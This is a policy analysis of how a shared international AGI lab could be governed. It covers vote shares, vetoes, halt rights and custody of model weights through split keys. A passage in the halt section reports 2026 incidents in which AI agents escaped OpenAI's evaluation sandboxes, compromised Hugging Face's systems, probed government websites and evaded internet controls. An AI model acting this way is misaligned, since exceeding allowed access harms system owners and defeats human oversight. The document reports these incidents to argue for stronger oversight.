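MacAskill's draft treaty copies Intelsat's two stages, but the timing is much worse for partners. The members would agree on definitive arrangements no later than five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's committee had to report within a year of the satellites becoming operational. A partner in the shared lab might have to wait all five years, and by then it might have nothing left to offer in exchange for more votes. A fixed calendar date within the first few years would protect partners better.

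### MacAskill's split

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. He reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Non-founding members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

MacAskill defends giving the United States a majority of the votes as realistic, because it leads in AI and the most likely alternative is a project that it dominates even more. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, which MacAskill considers an advantage because it is faster. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes.

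The eight other founders would share 15%, or less than 2% each on average. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board of governors, so an unequal split could leave a founder without one. If the 15% were divided in proportion to the size of the founders' economies, New Zealand's share would be roughly 0.2%.

If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 votes out of 100 and wins every ordinary vote even if all the other members oppose it. A major decision takes 66.7 votes, so to pass one the United States needs 14.7 of the other 48, or about 31%. Intelsat's 1964 rule required almost the same fraction, 32%. The other members' 48 votes fall short of two-thirds, so the United States can block every major decision.

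The eight partners cannot block anything with their votes alone. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, and they have 15. They would also need more than half of the 33 votes held by later buyers and states in good standing, the voters Washington could most easily win over with trade or aid.

MacAskill's rule that companies cannot vote makes this considerably worse. If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 votes are left, and the American 52 are 67.5% of them. That is more than the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so the United States could pass them on the weighted count without any partner. It would reach exactly two-thirds if companies owned 22 of the 23 points, which would leave 78 votes.

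Companies might not want that much, but unsold shares could have the same effect. If shares carry no votes until they are sold, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes while the lab was choosing its developer and writing the constraints on its models' behaviour.

The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether the 10% reserve would vote. It lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership but not among those of good standing. If the reserve doesn't vote, companies would need to buy just 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the vote.

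| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share of the votes | Can the US alone reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% reserve | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, for major decisions. The threshold would then stay at 66.7 votes however many shares companies bought. With only 77 votes available, any group with more than 10.3 could block a decision, and the eight partners together have 15. MacAskill's draft sets the threshold at two-thirds of "vote share", which leaves unclear whether non-voting equity counts. The partners have a collective veto only if it does.

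In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs agreement from at least two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would have to persuade five partners, and any four could stop it. The four chip-supply states (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could do this alone, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the United States had those four English-speaking partners on its side, it would need only one chip state. Because this rule counts states, it works the same way whoever buys the shares. Where the United States reaches two-thirds of the votes alone, this rule is the partners' only safeguard.

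But the test is missing from the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. He calls the note work in progress, so this is probably an oversight. It would be a serious problem for a partner that signed the current text, because amending the treaty is itself a major decision, and a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the voting rules on its own.

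It could also help itself reach that figure. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes excluding a willing government from membership but not the price or timing of share sales, so an ordinary majority could presumably set those. A price that suited trillion-dollar companies better than it suited governments would raise the American share of the votes without an amendment.

### Consultation without votes

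Belfield doubts that Washington would accept formal votes for its partners. He thinks that consensus, one vote per state and the weighting used by the International Monetary Fund each risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions itself and notify or consult allies and companies.

The partners would still have what Belfield, following the economist Albert Hirschman, calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate conditions before joining, raise objections later, and withdraw if the Americans ignored them. The United States would therefore have to behave in a way that most of them could more or less accept. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35 aircraft. Its partners fall into three tiers according to what they pay, and the tiers differ in technology transfer, the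 right to bid for subcontracts and the order of access. The United States gets first access to the most advanced capabilities.

Belfield also sees a safety benefit in consultation. Officials who have to explain a plan to several allied governments must produce evidence for it, so a single leader is less likely to make a very risky decision on a hunch. That seems right, and it would hold even if no partner had a vote.

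However, the arrangement protects the partners only if they can credibly threaten to leave, and that threat weakens over time for a government that has forgone its own programme. It is most credible before the government has paid in and sent its researchers abroad. Belfield's fallback for spurned allies is a joint project without the United States, which he calls very much a second-best alternative, partly because East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Leaving can even strengthen the leading state, since under Intelsat's 1964 agreement, for example, a departing member's votes passed to the remaining members in proportion to their quotas.

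Belfield may still be right about what Washington would offer. A government that cut off allied users in June 2026, apparently without considering them, seems unlikely to accept being outvoted by them. A determined leading state could also ignore a formal vote as easily as it could ignore advice. But overriding a vote would openly breach a treaty, whereas a government that had promised only to consult its partners could reject their advice without breaking its word. Patell and Guest's argument about public promises applies here.

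### Buying influence with shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares. A foreign government could invest through a sovereign wealth fund, perhaps up to 20% per country, and would get votes and profits like any other shareholder.

Bostrom's case for this is mostly practical. Property and company law have held up for a long time, while a treaty organisation for AGI would be new and untested. Private investors could fund the work. Wealthy and powerful American shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure, and their opposition would also protect foreign shareholders. He does not claim great confidence in the model and offers it for comparison with the alternatives.

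The gap between money and votes could be far wider in Bostrom's proposal than in MacAskill's plan. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that key parties could get the 1,000-vote class as founder shares. Suppose that founders own 1% of the company's shares, all in that class, and everybody else owns one-vote shares. For every 100 shares, the founders would have 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%. A government that bought a fifth of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2%.

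Better share terms would not remove the larger weakness, which is that the host state's law overrides the shareholders. Bostrom acknowledges that the host could stop the company from developing or selling a product, and might restrict exports of the best AI. The American committee that reviews foreign investment can cap foreign ownership of a firm, or limit the votes and information that foreign investors get. The order of June 2026 bound Anthropic regardless of what its owners wanted, so a foreign government with 20% of the company would have lost access to the model even though it kept its shares.

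A foreign government could also influence the company by regulating its products at home, using ordinary diplomacy, or suing in American courts if the company were a public benefit corporation (a legal form with a stated public mission) and neglected that mission. Bostrom would like the United States to promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Those promises would help investors, but a partner needs a promise of access to the models, which share ownership doesn't provide. The host would also collect most of the tax on the profits.

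Bostrom concedes that this degree of participation is "certainly not enough" to make American rivals such as China abandon their own efforts. Allies that had to forgo a programme would have a similar complaint. His model suits a government that wants a stake in the profits and intends to keep its other options open.

### How large a share could the leading state keep?

Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes can block a major decision. The United States could therefore drop from the 52% it has in MacAskill's plan to 34% and keep its veto over major decisions. It would no longer be able to make ordinary decisions alone, and the other members could outvote it on them if they voted together.

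Suppose the United States held 40% of the votes, the share Intelsat settled on, and eight partners held 7.5% each. The United States would need two partners for an ordinary majority, while the partners could win without it only if at least seven of the eight agreed. The eight partners can be grouped in 256 ways, and in 238 of them adding the American vote turns defeat into victory. Each partner's vote is decisive in only 14 of the 256 possible groupings of the other members. Measured by its share of all these decisive votes, the United States would hold about 68% of the power with 40% of the votes.

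Washington could reasonably object that the calculation treats every grouping as equally likely. MacAskill himself suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, to improve their bargaining power. If that coalition outlived the negotiations, it would hold 60% of the votes and could run the lab's daily business against the wishes of the member that paid the most. The worry is plausible, since the Europeans negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc. A 40% share would reassure the partners, but it would also give the leading state a reason to build the lab alone. Washington accepted a 40% share in Intelsat only after almost nine years on better terms.

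Leaving the United States its 52% and borrowing Intelsat's 1964 formula looks like an easier bargain. A major decision would need the largest member's vote plus 12.5 percentage points, so the partners could never outvote the United States, and the United States could never pass a major decision alone. This holds even if companies own all the shares for sale. The American share would then be 67.5% and the threshold 80%, so the United States would need 12.5 of the other members' 32.5 points. Small states in good standing might supply those votes for little in return, so the treaty should also require the approval of six of the nine founders. The partners could not push their own projects through, but a government that fears betrayal mostly needs to be able to block decisions.

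Votes based on use, as in Intelsat after 1973, have some appeal for AI because the countries that depended most on the models would gain influence. Members could measure use by the computing power each country's requests consumed. But a leading state that controlled access could shrink a partner's vote by rationing that partner's use. The Hawaiian phone calls of 1964 also show how much vote shares can depend on what the members agree to count. Fixed shares are cruder but harder to manipulate.

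A lab without the United States would have the same problem. If votes in Leicht's lab followed the size of each economy and the European Union voted as one member, the Union would have more than four-fifths of the core members' votes. Canada would then be about as exposed to the Union as it would be to the United States in MacAskill's lab. Giving the Union's member states separate votes would help only if they did not agree on a common position beforehand, and they routinely do. Like America's partners, Canada and Australia would need a rule that counts the number of states as well as money for decisions that could hurt them.

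## Which decisions should a partner be able to block?

A partner with 2% of the votes could still be fairly safe if it could block the few decisions that would hurt it most. This is negative control, the power to stop others from doing something with the model. Positive control is the power to use the model even if other members object. A partner with only negative control could veto any release and still lose access to the model during a dispute.

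### Two keys for one missile

Britain had this kind of control over American missiles between 1959 and 1963. The Royal Air Force operated 60 Thor missiles in England, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two keys were meant to let either government block a launch.

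The British and American keys gave the two sides less equal control than they appeared to. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the system was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles on their own in a crisis, but that the Americans could hardly have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. The side with more people on site therefore had the stronger veto, and in a shared lab that side would be the host state.

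Time pressure weakened the American key further. The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which meant the force would need at least 24 hours to get ready. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in 1960 the allies decided to keep the warheads fitted, which cut the delay to 15 minutes. After that, American custody rested largely on one key. Partners in a shared lab should expect similar pressure on any safeguard that slows the work.

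Britain's veto also covered only nuclear forces based in Britain. Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would speak personally before committing them to an attack, but the United States kept the right to move its own air force units elsewhere. Copying a model's weights is quicker and harder to detect than moving bombers, so a partner's veto over one data centre is worth little if the leading state holds a second copy in another.

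### What belongs on the list

Reserved matters are decisions that an ordinary majority cannot make. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has a fairly full list of them, though with some odd gaps. For each decision that might be reserved, it helps to ask whether the lab could undo a mistake and how much harm a partner could do by blocking a good proposal.

A veto over releasing a model's weights is the easiest to justify, because a release cannot be undone once others have copied the weights, while wrongly blocking one only keeps the model unreleased. Unlike most other rights in the bargain, this veto also lowers the risk of theft and weapons use.

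A partner has almost as good a claim to a say over what the model is trained to value and refuse, which developers set out in a document often called a model specification. MacAskill wants this document to prevent the model from being loyal to any single country or person, and a partner could hardly check for such loyalty just by using the model. But he would require partners' consent only for the constraints on the document, which seems right. If every change needed several governments' consent, the lab could not quickly block a newly discovered way of getting weapons advice out of the model. A sensible rule would let staff tighten the refusals on their own authority but require the members' consent to loosen them.

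It is harder to decide whether a partner should be able to block deployment. A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, so a partner may want time to repair its own hospitals and power grid before a release. But releases also bring in the money, and a government might block one to protect a domestic company. The treaty would also have to define deployment. MacAskill's reserved decisions include when to deploy a model, but he doesn't say whether this includes use inside the lab. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of OpenAI's internal evaluations, and a veto over public release would not have covered them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that an outside supervisor should be able to stop three things: training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated capability,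 and agents working outside a sealed test environment. The third would cover cases like the one at OpenAI.

MacAskill's list does not include military use as a separate item, although partners may fear it most. A general veto over military use is unrealistic, since Washington would not let New Zealand block an American defence system. A narrower veto might be acceptable, covering any use against another member and any work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would protect partners from the lab they paid for and reduce the danger to everyone else. But it would be hard to enforce, because a government that can run the model in secret could break the rule without the other members knowing.

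Under MacAskill's rule, excluding a willing applicant from membership is a major decision that takes two-thirds of the votes, so a partner that distrusts an applicant has to assemble that majority to keep it out. Japan might well want to block China, for example. Each new member adds people who could leak secrets, so the treaty could let applicants invest easily but allow a few founders to block their access to those secrets.

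The choice of contractor decides which country's law governs the staff and the models. The export order of June 2026 gave partners an obvious reason to care whether the developer is American. A veto over this choice does little harm, because the lab rarely makes it and the partners still have money and talent to withhold the first time. Replacing a company that has already built the models would be very expensive, so a veto over renewing its contract would probably achieve less.

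### What vetoes cost

Every veto also blocks some good proposals. Suppose nine members each have an independent 95% chance of consenting to a sound proposal. If consent must be unanimous, the proposal passes 63% of the time (0.95⁹). If six of the nine are enough, it passes more than 99.9% of the time. A bad proposal that each member has a 50% chance of supporting passes 0.2% of the time under unanimity and 25% of the time under the six-of-nine rule.

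| Approvals needed | A sound proposal passes | Ten sound proposals all pass | A bad proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 63% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 8 of 9 | 93% | 48% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 99.2% | 92% | 9% |
| 6 of 9 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 25% |

If every partner had to agree to each decision, a lab that needed ten approvals to get from a training plan to a released model would almost never finish. Requiring seven partners to approve a decision instead of six seems worthwhile, since it would stop most of the bad proposals that six would let through and few of the good ones. The higher threshold would suit irreversible decisions, such as releasing the weights.

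Assuming that members decide independently makes the six-of-nine rule look better than it is. Suppose instead that the four chip-supply states always vote together and consent with probability 0.95 as a group, while the other five still decide separately. The chance of unanimity rises to 74%, because there are in effect six voters instead of nine. But when the four refuse, only five votes remain and the proposal fails, so the six-of-nine rule blocks a sound proposal about one time in 20, compared with one in about 1,500 before. If all nine members always voted together, both rules would pass 95% of sound proposals.

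Members' interests can also conflict. If a rule helps countries that make chips and hurts countries that buy them, unanimity is close to impossible, even if the average chance of consent is high. Governments also withhold consent to win concessions, so the drawbacks of a veto include the side deals needed to get agreement. But members can trade concessions across several proposals, and Intelsat's members decided most things unanimously. The table is therefore only a rough guide.

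The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members fail to agree. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if every approver must sign each new restriction that AI chips would themselves enforce, the most risk-tolerant approver effectively decides how strict the rules are. If every member must approve each new training run, the most cautious one decides how fast the lab moves. A partner worried about safety would therefore want to require many approvals for dangerous activities and few for new restrictions. Applying the same high threshold to both, as MacAskill's proposal does for major decisions, makes it hard to add a safeguard once the lab is running.

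Some proposals avoid the problem by having few voters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with a council of just the United States and China, because an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties have to agree on changes. With two members, unanimity passes 90% of the sound proposals in the example. But the partners would have no vote, so this speed is of little use to them.

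### The committee above Urenco

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, shows how governments can hold vetoes without running the business. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the arrangement in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970 and reproduced in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each country has one representative with one vote on a Joint Committee, which decides everything unanimously. In the earlier example, three members would agree unanimously on 86% of sound proposals.

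The treaty limits the committee to a list of subjects. It decides on safeguards against weapons use, on secrecy, and on any transfer of technology or equipment outside the three countries. It also approves the sites of major plants and the joint companies' founding documents. Its directives on these subjects bind the companies. While the first plants were under construction, the committee also approved contract terms with major financial consequences, but the treaty ended that power once capacity reached a stated level. A shared lab could similarly give partners close oversight of spending for only the first few years.

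Management makes all other decisions. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and two German utilities jointly own the rest. Urenco says the governments' role under the treaty is to supervise non-proliferation, while shareholder agreements define the role of the owners and the board. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, each of the three shareholders appoints two non-executive directors, who sit with two executives and a chairman. A sale of shares also needs the committee's consensus, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted.

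The arrangement was tested in June 2026, when the British government asked Urenco to help it produce reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's submarine reactors use weapon-grade uranium. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but submarine fuel is not a weapon, and Britain could in any case build a separate plant. The Joint Committee can refuse exports to outsiders, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that it has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member or attach new conditions to their supply.

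The other governments could still stop the project through company votes. The firm that makes the centrifuges belongs half to Urenco and half to the French company Orano, so the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives to vote against supplying them. The panel doubts that any will. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain, when the company was founded, had reserved the right to use the technology for defence. Because such a vote would technically be an internal corporate matter, it is unclear how much the public would learn about it.

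The members of a shared lab are its most likely military users, so a veto that covers only military use by outsiders would miss the main danger. The reserved matters would have to include members' own military use, and the veto should belong to a committee of governments, so that a refusal is a treaty decision rather than an instruction to a company director.

Leicht also keeps governments out of the technical work, but his design contains no veto. The governments' envoys to the lab, whom he calls "project czars", would have ministerial or similar rank and strong teams modelled on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. They would explain the lab to their governments, tell those governments when they were getting in the way, and warn the lab when it came close to a "non-negotiable" policy. Leicht wants this structure entirely separate from the lab's operations because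 he fears that bureaucracy would slow the lab down.

This would probably work well for everyday disagreements. But Leicht doesn't explain what happens if the lab's leaders are told that a policy is non-negotiable and carry on anyway. Governments could threaten to withhold the next payment, but they would already have committed most of their money. The Almelo committee has firm powers over a fixed list of decisions, but may be slow to notice trouble. A partner would do best with both, because the czars' teams would know what the lab was doing and a committee with a short list of vetoes could act on what they found.

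### The right to halt

A right to halt applies to activity already under way, so it needs different rules from the vetoes described so far, which stop something before it starts. A committee can take a month to review a proposal, but it can't take a month to decide whether to halt a model that is attacking computers.

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ended before a committee that needed a week's notice could have met. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*,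 2026).

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run evaded internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also promised to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed those incidents.

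One company's managers made all these decisions. They stopped without asking any government's permission and kept the decision to restart for themselves. A shared lab should be able to stop at least as quickly, but its members would want more say over when it resumes.

Noticing the problem took the longest. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Partners with a right to halt therefore need their own people inside the lab, with access to its logs. This creates a security risk, since each observer could leak or be recruited by a foreign service. Two or three observers from each of nine members would add little to a staff of thousands, but they would see the most sensitive material.

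A sensible rule would let a few members stop the lab but require many to agree before it starts again. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. American bombers in the 1950s followed a related principle. On a warning of attack, they could take off at once but could not fly past a specified line without a further order, so the step that commanders could not reverse required much more authority.

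Suppose each of nine members has a 30% chance of recognising a real danger in time. If any one member can order a halt, the lab stops for 96% of real dangers. If five must agree, it stops for only 10%. But if each member also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each month, a lab that any one member can halt will stop needlessly about once a year. If two must agree, needless halts fall to about one in 24 years, and the lab still stops for 80% of real dangers. These figures are invented and again assume independence, but they suggest that two members may be a better threshold than one.

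Requiring many governments to consent also depends on being able to reach them. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles, recalled that nobody at the Air Ministry or the American Strategic Air Command answered his calls during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though one of his senior officers remembered constant contact. The treaty should still specify what a government's silence means, and it should never mean consent to restart.

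A partner could also use the right to halt as blackmail, stopping a training run until it received a larger share of the profits or a concession on trade. If a lab cost $500 billion over four years, as Leicht estimates for his, it would spend about $340 million a day, and most of that spending would continue during a halt. A government that could halt all work indefinitely could therefore demand very large concessions. Requiring two members to agree to a halt would reduce this risk but not remove it, because two governments could act together.

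Time limits help more. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. If a halt lapsed after 72 hours, a blackmailer could threaten at most about $1 billion of wasted spending, including its own share. The blackmailer could then order another halt, so the treaty should bar repeated halts on the same grounds. Aarne and Petrie face a similar problem with chip rules that expire unless every approver signs a new version, because a single approver could shut everything down by refusing. They would let a majority extend the existing rules while the argument continues.

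Limiting what a halt can stop would also protect the members, because a partner that could switch off the models hospitals and armies already use could cut off everyone else. Halts should normally apply to training, new releases and agents outside a test environment, while the last model to pass its safety review stays in service. If that model proves dangerous, members may have to switch it off too, but that should require more than two of them.

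A review by technical staff could separate safety concerns from bargaining. A panel of engineers would decide within the 72 hours whether the halt had a plausible technical reason. If it found none, the work would resume automatically. If it found one, the halt would continue until the problem was fixed and six of the nine founders agreed to restart. The panel would have to renew its finding every month. Otherwise, four founders could keep the lab closed long after the danger had passed.

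The weak point is the engineers' independence. Most of the people able to judge a frontier model would be the lab's own staff, and in an American-led lab many would depend on American employers or security clearances. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, propose paying supervisors from a pooled fund and publishing the name and reasons of anyone who overrides a halt. Their paper is about private companies, where the supervisors would answer to an independent body. In a shared lab, the governments that appointed the panel would also be parties to the dispute, so the treaty would have to give panel members fixed terms and stop any single government from dismissing them. The panel also could not judge a complaint that another member country was using a perfectly working model against a partner. That complaint would have to go to the committee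 of governments, under the veto on military use.

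## Who should hold the model weights?

A veto cannot stop someone who already has a copy of the weights from using the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) works through a scenario in which a state steals a model from an American developer. According to the paper, a thief could use the full model, in some cases for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

The lab could leave the weights with the host, give every member a full copy, place a copy with a trustee, or encrypt the weights with a key split among the members. These options protect partners against different risks and vary greatly in how vulnerable they leave the weights to theft.

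### One holder, nine holders or a trustee

Belfield's US-led partnership comes close to custody by the host alone. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. One site is easier to guard than nine, and fewer people would come near the weights. Belfield accepts that Washington would worry about spies among its partners. He mentions Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. But he also lists several Americans who did the same, so excluding partners would remove only some of the insider threat. The arrangement gives partners no protection against the host seizing the weights, because the host would already have them.

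Belfield also considers sending the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which could adapt the model and offer access to it there. Inspectors would watch for copying and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison makes the scheme look safer than it is, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice a missing fuel rod, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Power-station fuel also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the weights can be used as they are.

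Still, a full copy of the weights is the simplest way to give a partner positive control, provided it has enough chips to run the model. This protection fades over time because the partner would not receive the next model.

In an escrow arrangement, a trustee such as a neutral state would hold a copy of the weights and release it only under agreed conditions. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have a similar deal that gives them the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A shared lab's treaty might require the trustee to release the weights to a partner whose access had stopped for 30 days, if the committee of governments had not approved the stoppage.

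The difficulty is deciding who certifies that the condition has been met. The escrow is useless if the host can block the release, and little better than nine full copies if any partner can trigger it alone. A panel with fixed terms, like the one suggested earlier for halts, could make the decision. The trustee also has to know that the host has deposited the real model, not an older or damaged one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a method designed for audits, in which secure computers produce a certificate for the model that an auditor tested, and users compare it with a certificate attached to each answer they receive. A trustee could compare its deposited copy with the live model in the same way. But once the trustee has released the weights, it cannot take them back after the dispute ends.

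### How a six-of-nine key works

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the nine founding members, if this is technically feasible. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders, or six, agreed. He intends this to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. The footnotes suggest using Shamir's secret sharing or something similar.

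The lab would first encrypt the weights, making the file unreadable to anyone without the key. The file may be terabytes in size, but the key is typically 32 bytes, so it is easier to split the key than the file. The encrypted file can then be stored wherever is convenient.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published his way of splitting a secret in 1979. The secret becomes the constant term of a randomly chosen polynomial, as *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) explains, and each holder gets a share that reveals nothing by itself. The simplest case needs two holders out of three. Suppose the secret is 7. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One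 holder alone knows a single point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that one share does not even make some secrets likelier than others.)

To require six of nine shares, the lab replaces the line with a curve that has six unknown coefficients and gives each founder one point on it as its share. Any six points determine the curve, and therefore the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. To run the model, six governments send their shares to the computers that will run it, which rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. In a more secure version, each holder does part of the decryption and the computers combine the results, so the whole key never exists in one place.

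Nobody can read the stored weights unless six holders cooperate or a thief compromises six of them, and any four holders can keep the weights locked by refusing. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) points out that the key survives the loss of some shares. In this case the members could lose three. Every founder's share counts the same, so New Zealand's is worth as much as that of the United States, which has 52% of the votes. This gives technical force to the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions, which is missing from MacAskill's draft treaty.

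The draft treaty also lacks a split key. It gives the organisation ownership of the models but doesn't specify who holds the key, and its list of major decisions doesn't include custody. If custody counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could presumably change it with its own majority.

Even if the treaty guaranteed a split key, no partner could run the model alone. The split key would protect the weights from seizure, but it would not protect a partner from losing access. If Washington blocked Japan's access during a trade dispute, Japan would hold only one of the nine key shares, and the model would keep running for everyone else. To stop the model, Japan would have to persuade three other founders to refuse the next decryption.

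That threat works only if the lab has to decrypt the weights again. Chips that already have the key could go on running the model for months, so the lab would have to delete the key from them regularly and ask for new approvals. Suppose the key expires every day and each holder answers a request with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Fewer than six would answer on about one day in 1,500, so the lab would lose a day's work every four years or so. If the key expired every hour, with the same odds, the lab would lose an hour about every two months. Those delays seem tolerable, but expiring keys would also let four members switch off models that hospitals and armies use. The lab would probably want short-lived keys for its newest models and longer-lived keys for models in public service, although that would make the models in public service easier to seize.

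The eight partners hold eight of the nine shares, so any six of them could decrypt the weights without American consent if they had the encrypted file and enough chips. An order like the one of June 2026, which applied to all foreigners at once, might well unite them. Storing the encrypted file in several partner countries would therefore turn the split key into a collective escrow, with the partners as their own trustees. Washington could object that it had agreed to a lock against seizure and was getting a way for its partners to leave with the model. It could ask for a lock that needs its own consent as well as five partners' consent. This would still prevent an American seizure, but the partners could no longer recover the model after a general cut-off.

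Split custody also begins too late to stop a determined host. The weights exist unencrypted while the lab is training the model, and somebody has to create the key. If the training runs on American soil under an American contractor, the host could copy either one before the founders receive their shares of the key. Members can create a key jointly, so that nobody sees all of it, but they cannot train the model that way at any reasonable cost. They would need their own people present during training. Even then, as with the Thor missiles, two keys offer less protection when one side has far more people on site.

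### What a thief would need

To illustrate how much custody affects the risk of theft, suppose that each site with a full copy of the weights has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, independently of the other sites. Nobody has measured this probability, and it could be much higher for a lab that many intelligence services want to break into.

If only the host has a copy, the risk of theft is 2% a year. With nine full copies, the chance that somebody steals at least one within a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%. Over five years, it is 60%, compared with 10% for the single copy. One theft is enough, because the thief can make more copies.

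Now suppose that each of the nine founders holds one share of a split key and that thieves have the same 2% chance of stealing each share. The thieves need at least six shares in the same year, before the members replace them. The chance of that is about 5 in a billion.

| Arrangement | Protects partners against seizure by the host? | Protects one partner against a cut-off? | Yearly chance of theft (illustrative) |
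|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | No | No | 2% |
| Full copy for every member | Yes, for models already delivered | Yes, until the copy is out of date | 16.6% |
| Copy in escrow | Partly, once the trustee releases it | Yes, after a delay | 4% before release |
| Split key, six of nine | Yes, if the host has no secret copy | No | Almost zero for the stored file |

The figure of 5 in a billion is not credible because it assumes that the nine founders fail independently. If they all keep their shares on the same type of device, one flaw could expose every share. If there is a 1% yearly chance that a hostile state finds and uses such a flaw, the risk is at least 1% a year, however many shares there are. The founders should therefore buy their devices from different makers.

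### The weakest place the model runs

Running the model is a bigger problem than dependence among the founders. Encrypted weights are safe in storage, but a computer needs them in readable form to answer a question, so the lab has to decrypt them at every site that runs the model. If it did this in nine countries, and each site had a 2% chance of losing the weights, the risk of theft would be back at 16.6%, and splitting the key would have done nothing to reduce it.

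The sites are unlikely to be equally secure. Suppose eight each have a 0.5% yearly risk of a breach and the ninth has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 13.5%. Making the eight good sites perfect would only reduce it to 10%, while bringing the ninth up to their standard would reduce it to 4.4%. A partner that insists on running the model at home is therefore asking the other members to accept its security, and they have good reason to ask for inspections in return.

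The usual proposal is to use protected hardware. Some chips can decrypt and process data in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip can also send a signed report of the code it is running, so a government can check the code remotely before releasing its share of the decryption key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a lab could encrypt weights so that only certain chips can ever decrypt them. Anyone who knew where those chips were would then know where the model could run.

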